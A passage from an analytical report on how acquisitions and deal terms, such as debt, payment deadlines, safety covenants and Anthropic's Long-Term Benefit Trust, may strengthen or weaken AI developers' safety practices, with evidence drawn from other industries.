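| Developer B, bought in 2029 | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| Developer C, never bought | 40 | 32 | 28 |

Between 2026 and 2028, A's testing fell by 15 days and C's by 8, so A's acquisition shortened its testing by about 7 days. Comparing A with B, which had no new owner yet, gives the same estimate. Between 2028 and 2030, B's testing fell by 12 days and C's by 4, so B's acquisition shortened its testing by about 8 days. Comparing B with A instead would give an estimate of only 2 days, because A's new owner was still cutting its testing.

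Researchers should fix the outcomes before they see any data, so that they cannot pick whichever one got worse. Four would cover much of what a new owner might change:

- time allowed for testing, counted in days from when testers receive a nearly finished model until its release;
- the share of computing power that safety staff actually used in a year, as opposed to the share the company promised;
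- the delay between releasing a model and publishing its safety report;
- safety-staff turnover, with resignations, dismissals and internal transfers counted separately.

If the four outcomes were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 19 per cent. The researchers could reduce this by naming one main outcome in advance, such as time allowed for testing, or by using a stricter threshold for all four.

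The researchers would then match each acquired developer with others of similar age, size, country and business model whose outcomes had followed the same trend before the deal. But the closest matches will often be direct competitors, and the deal may change their conduct too, as drug mergers changed the conduct of rival drug makers. Developers whose deals collapsed shortly before completion could form another comparison group, since they had also wanted to sell and attracted a buyer. The researchers would have to leave out those whose deals collapsed because the buyer found a safety problem.

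### Data from disclosure laws

Developers keep most of these figures private, but three American states have passed laws requiring some disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Stelling and colleagues explain that it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models used only inside the company. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

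These laws will give researchers dated versions of each framework, so they can check whether a developer weakened its promises after a deal. California also requires developers to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. This makes reporting delays easy to measure but less informative, because the delay should be zero at every developer that obeys the law.

Incident reports will be less useful for comparing acquired developers with others. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. But these reports go to officials, and California plans to publish only anonymous combined figures, which researchers could not use for this comparison.

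California and Illinois also protect employees who report serious dangers. The Future of Life Institute notes that both states require an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These updates are not public. Microsoft and Siemens voluntarily publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, and similar figures from AI developers would give outsiders a rare way to compare safety culture before and after a deal.

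None of the three laws requires a developer to publish how long it tested a model, how much computing power its safety staff used or how many of those staff left. The laws also apply in full only to large developers. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies towards its $500 million threshold, so a start-up training very large models might first face the full requirements when a large company buys it. Its records would then begin with the deal, and researchers could not compare them with earlier ones.

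Audits could fill some of these gaps. A deal in 2030 would be the first to follow two years of Illinois audits. Federal action may produce evidence sooner. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. If those auditors recorded the four outcomes every year, even confidentially, researchers could later ask for the figures from the years around each deal.

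## Which deal terms predict weaker or stronger safety practices

A comparison of acquired and independent developers treats all deals alike, although their contracts differ greatly. One investor may accept shares without votes, while another pays only if the developer reaches a revenue target. Nobody has compared AI deals term by term, so most of the evidence for the grades below comes from other industries. A grade measures how well the evidence supports an effect on safety, not how large the effect is:

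- good, if statistical studies in at least two industries agree;
- fair, if one study examines something close to the term, or if records from a real case trace its effect;
- poor, if there is only theory, or cases that fit several explanations.

| Term | Likely effect on safety practices | Closest evidence elsewhere | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's votes and board seats | Small, or depends on the investor | Workplace injuries after buyouts | Fair |
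| Milestone payments and deadlines | Weaker | BP's bonus scheme | Fair |
| Debt | Weaker | Recalls and workplace injuries | Good |
| Dependence on the investor for computing power | Either | Nursing homes that rent their buildings | Poor |
| Exclusivity | Either | Recalls at companies with few suppliers | Poor |
| Staff retention pay | Either | Departures from acquired start-ups | Poor |
| Promised autonomy | Stronger at first, then fading | Ben & Jerry's under Unilever | Fair |
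| Safety covenant with a named enforcer | Stronger for whatever the enforcer checks | Nursing home staffing, restaurant inspections | Fair |
| Mission lock | Depends on who controls the lock | Very few companies | Poor |

### Votes, board seats and payment targets

An investor with votes can help replace a chief executive who delays a model, or one who skips tests. In Cohn and colleagues' study of buyouts, injury rates did not fall more at companies where the new owner had added directors, which suggests that board seats alone change little. Investors in AI developers have also had influence without seats, as when Microsoft helped reverse Altman's dismissal while it had no seat on OpenAI's board. Denying an investor votes therefore removes one way to press for speed, but the investor can still use its money and supply contracts to do so.

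Payments tied to targets are more worrying. The legal scholar Gad Weiss argues that investors who pay in stages can use the next payment to make a start-up give safety a lower priority (cited in Fried and Reiter 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). At BP's Texas City refinery, staff closed a smaller share of process safety tasks after managers stopped counting that share toward bonuses. The clearest AI examples are Microsoft's revenue goal for OpenAI and Google's conditional financing for Anthropic, though no public document shows that either led the developer to shorten a safety test.

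A release deadline is more likely to discourage safety testing if missing it forfeits the whole payment than if the payment shrinks gradually. Suppose an investor will pay $1 billion if a developer releases a model by 31 December, and the testers want three weeks past that date for a test that would reduce expected losses from accidents by $300 million. If the whole payment lapses on 1 January, the test costs $1 billion and the developer will probably skip it. If the payment instead shrinks by $10 million a day, the test costs $210 million and is worth doing. The contract could also pause the deadline during safety tests, but the developer could then call any delay a test, so someone independent would have to confirm that testing was under way.

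### Debt

Of the nine terms, debt has the best evidence as a predictor of weaker safety practices. Recalls and workplace injuries are more common at companies with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that injury rates rise after unexpected cash shortages, which is harder to attribute to badly run companies borrowing more. The main counterevidence is that companies bought with borrowed money do not seem to have cut their long-term research.

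Anthropic's notes to Broadcom carry a higher interest rate if Anthropic issues them during a breach of the contract, so borrowing would become more expensive when the company was already in difficulty. A lender could reduce the pressure by letting a developer pause payments while it holds back a model for safety reasons. The lender would presumably charge more interest for such a loan, and the difference would measure how much the developer was willing to pay to be able to delay a release.

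### Computing power and exclusivity

Most of what is public about these two terms comes from the US Federal Trade Commission. In January 2025 its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The Commission had ordered the companies to hand over information about the deals. It found several kinds of term:

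- the cloud companies received shares in the developers and, in some cases, part of their revenue;
- some of them also received rights to be consulted, rights of control, or exclusivity, to varying degrees;
- the developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services;
- the developers got computing power at a discount;
- the partners shared technology and confidential information, including financial information and details of how models performed.

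The report raised concerns about competition: the deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, make it expensive for the developers in the deals to change supplier, and give the cloud companies information that their rivals lacked. It did not examine safety, but the same terms could affect safety too.

The spending requirement limits what a developer can do with the money. If an investor puts in $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on the investor's cloud services, that $3 billion can pay for processors to run safety tests but not for people to design the tests. A developer short of safety researchers would gain less from this deal than from $4 billion it could spend freely.

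A supplier that dislikes a safeguard can also threaten to slow deliveries to a developer that depends on it, as Anthropic's largest investors could. But a developer with a secure supply of processors may find it easier to set some aside for testing than one that buys whatever it can find each month. The closest evidence, from nursing homes that rent their buildings, does not show whether higher rents made care worse, so the grade for dependence is poor.

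Exclusive deals commonly require a developer to buy computing power from only one supplier, as OpenAI did with Microsoft, or to let only one company sell its models. A developer tied to one supplier can't easily leave if that supplier wants faster releases, and an exclusive distributor has a reason to launch quickly, before its exclusive period ends. Yet Kini and colleagues found fewer recalls at companies with few suppliers, perhaps because a company can check a small number of partners more carefully. An exclusive partner with access to confidential test results might also notice a dangerous model that outsiders would miss, but it could report the danger only if its contract allowed it to, and such contracts usually require secrecy.

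### Staff retention pay

Buyers often promise the target's staff a large payment if they stay for a few years, which should help safety by keeping the people who know how the models fail. In J. Daniel Kim's study, about a third of start-up employees left within a year of an acquisition. Kim did not test whether retention pay reduces these departures, and nobody has tested whether it makes products safer.

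Such payments can also discourage people from objecting. Suppose a safety researcher will receive $3 million if she is still employed after three years. In month 30, she considers opposing a launch, with a 20 per cent risk that her manager would dismiss her for it. Objecting would cost her $600,000 on average. If the buyer paid the same sum in monthly instalments, only $500,000 would still be outstanding, and the expected cost would be $100,000. A contract that paid her in full after a dismissal would eliminate this cost, but the buyer would want an exception for serious misconduct, and the two sides might disagree about what counts, as OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed in 2026 do.

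Shares have a similar effect on a whole workforce. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that calls employees paid in shares "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about the company's social mission. Shares may be one reason OpenAI's employees threatened to leave when the board dismissed Altman. But some former employees have acted against their financial interests, as Todor Markov did in Musk's lawsuit.

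### Promised autonomy: Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Founders who sell often ask the buyer to leave certain decisions to them. The best-documented promise of this kind is Unilever's to Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company whose founders had made political campaigns part of the business. When Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought it in 2000, the merger agreement created a separate board for the subsidiary. Independent directors controlled this board, chose their own successors, and could overrule Unilever to protect the company's "social mission" and "brand integrity". Unilever kept control of operations and finance.

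Ben & Jerry's signed contract with Unilever gave its directors authority over current decisions, a stronger promise than most AI developers have received. DeepMind's ethics board, for example, met once and had power only over an AI that nobody had built. For about two decades, Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled their disagreements in private, so outsiders cannot tell how often each side gave way.

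In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, because it did not want the ice cream sold in the occupied West Bank. Groups opposed to the decision then boycotted both companies. Seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion, and Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). The dispute was probably not the only cause of the fall, since Unilever also made an unpopular bid for another company during that time. Even so, the decision cost Unilever far more than Ben & Jerry's could earn.

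In 2022, Unilever bypassed the board by giving the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors sued, and the two sides settled that year. In a lawsuit that began in 2024, Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of censoring its statements on Gaza and on President Trump, and of removing a chief executive who supported its activism. Unilever denies the censorship and says the chief executive resigned voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

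In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, and kept a stake of just under 20 per cent. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit for Ben & Jerry's directors, counting years already served, and ended the terms of three, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January 2026 six of the eight board members had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever (Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026)). Ben & Jerry's also alleges that Magnum changed the bylaws so that the board could meet without any independent directors (ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026)). The independent directors' side calls the changes a purge, while Unilever calls them a lawful application of the rules (BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026)).

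*Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* (McQuiston, 2026) reports that the foundation joined the lawsuit after the parent companies stopped its funding under the merger agreement. The court later decided that this did not give the foundation the right to sue on the ice cream company's behalf.

In August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, ruling that the independent directors and the foundation could not bring them on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. He did not decide whether Unilever had censored anyone. He acknowledged that the limits on the directors' right to sue were in tension with the authority the agreement gave them over the social mission. But he found that their powers, which he called "limited and outlined exhaustively", did not include suing for the company, according to DairyReporter's *Judge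 dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue missed payments on their own behalf.

A founder could therefore negotiate a detailed promise and still leave nobody able to enforce most of it. The agreement would have been stronger if it had let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf, paid their legal costs, and required their consent to any change in the rules about who could serve. These terms would not have stopped the parent from underfunding the brand. The grade is fair because public records document what happened in detail, but they come from one company and concern political speech rather than safety.

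Fried and Reiter conclude instead that the Ben & Jerry's board harmed investors and defeated its own purpose, because its attempt to end sales in the occupied territories made those sales permanent. They call this danger "Ben & Jerry's risk" and think OpenAI's directors ran into it in 2023, when they tried to remove Altman and most of them lost their own seats. Because directors like these answer to nobody, they may do too much as well as too little.

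This is a useful warning, but the same events also support giving such directors more power, since Unilever decided on the permanent sales and the board could not stop them. The OpenAI comparison is weaker still, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, led to Altman's dismissal. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

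### Safety covenants with a named enforcer: OpenAI's conditions

A covenant is a promise in a contract to do or not do something. A safety covenant might require at least 30 days of testing for every new model, and name a person or institution that can sue if the developer allows only 20. The nearest evidence comes from nursing homes and restaurants, where new owners looked after what inspectors checked. The nursing homes also cut staff whom regulators watched less closely, so a covenant about testing time could lead a developer's owner to cut something else.

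OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025 is the only large AI deal with public conditions of this kind. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, not to oppose it. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had to keep the power to appoint and remove every director of the company. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures. The committee can also halt a release that meets the company's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

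Delaware's terms also say that when the company's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits. The chair of the safety committee may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

These terms fix the main defect at Ben & Jerry's, because a public official with no shares or board seat can go to court. They also give the safety committee power over individual releases, which DeepMind's board lacked.

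Critics doubt that the committee will use it. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that the conditions are stronger than earlier proposals, but that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Fried told Gioino that the directors are hardly more constrained than the 2023 directors were. But Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 with a non-voting observer seat at the company.

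The committee also acts late in the process. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee would have to learn of a problem, disagree with the chief executive and act before the launch. It depends on OpenAI's staff for most of what it knows, so the reorganisation of the company's preparedness work in July 2026 could affect it.

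The attorneys general who enforce the agreement can also change their minds, and because both are elected, their successors may have other priorities. If the structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement. A court might also be slow. If a model were a week from launch, the useful remedy would be an order to stop it, since damages two years later would do little for safety.

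### Mission locks: Anthropic's five classes of share

A mission lock goes further than a covenant, because it puts the power to choose directors in the hands of people who are supposed to care about the purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
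| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

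The F and T shares give power over different decisions. The trust fills four of the seven board seats. The founders use their share to fill the other three and to decide most other shareholder votes. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, Lichtenberg explains, their share is voted in the same proportions as Class A, so a serious disagreement among them would give public shareholders real influence. Amazon and Google cannot vote their N shares, but these generally convert to Class A if sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

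Strategic investors therefore have almost no formal way to press Anthropic for faster releases, although they keep their supply contracts and payment targets.

### Who can override the trust

Before the offering, Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, made this argument when Anthropic had not published the terms. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and think it makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who fear dismissal will not go too far. They accept that it also makes the trust less able to protect the public. In October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops, found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

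The offering introduced the founders' controlling vote and the employees' E shares. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Outside shareholders would struggle to do so in a general vote without the founders. The trustees now have more reason to worry about offending Anthropic's founders and employees than Amazon.

This may be an improvement, since staff who joined a company for its mission have a reason to defend it. But many of them also own shares. If the trust's directors blocked the release of a profitable model, the people able to overrule them would include thousands of employees whose savings depended on that release. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how quickly a workforce can unite against its board.

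The trust also has few outside enforcers. It is a purpose trust, which trustees manage to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), so no beneficiary can sue trustees who neglect the aim. Under the original agreement, the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders could enforce it, but the trust is meant to restrain those same parties. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation has the same weakness. Its directors must balance profit against the interests of others and the company's stated purpose, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue them for failing to do so.

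Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could still matter if somebody tried to buy it. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis says that Twitter's directors could not properly have refused Elon Musk's very high offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation, however, may weigh other things against the price. The experts in the article also say that the wording gives Anthropic wide leeway to decide what benefits humanity, so its directors could probably justify accepting such an offer as well.

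### Safety or founders' control?

Critics can argue that the structure mainly keeps the founders in charge. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, owns only about 2 per cent of the company, which would normally give him a very small share of the vote. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company, and the founders helped to select the first trustees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the board's nominating committee under a stock exchange exemption for controlled companies.

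The trustees' backgrounds give this argument some support. The four in office in October 2026 were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they form a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They could hire experts but would need to know when to consult them.

A seat on the board can matter more than any of this. The trust had the right to elect a majority of directors, but as of early October it had left one of its four seats empty since May. That left three directors the trust had elected and three it had not, and under the charter then in force Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

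Defenders can reply that the trust has real power when it fills its seats. A board majority can dismiss a chief executive, and the trust can replace its directors if they refuse to do so. The board also has a safety and risk committee, and in October both of its members were directors the trust had elected. loops adds that Anthropic has to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give the trust's directors time to object.

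The founders also have less commercial motives than most controlling shareholders. Their F share pays nothing, and each has promised to give away 80 per cent of his or her stock. The stock they keep could still be worth a lot. If Amodei owned 2 per cent of a company worth $1.5 trillion, his stake would be worth $30 billion, and he would have $6 billion left after keeping his promise.

Both sides could be right, because the structure protects Anthropic's decisions from investors much better than it protects the public from the founders. It lets the founders pay for careful testing that shareholders would object to, but if the founders come to want faster releases, the trust's directors are the only check on them. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to let the board decide on a risky release. A launch that the founders wanted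 and the trust's directors opposed would be a fair test, but no such dispute is public. In February 2026, while the trust existed, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but outsiders do not know whether the trustees agreed, objected or lacked the votes.

The trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share lapses once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes directors slower to replace, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. From then on, the trust would have the largest say in who runs Anthropic, and the quality of its trustees would matter far more than it does now.
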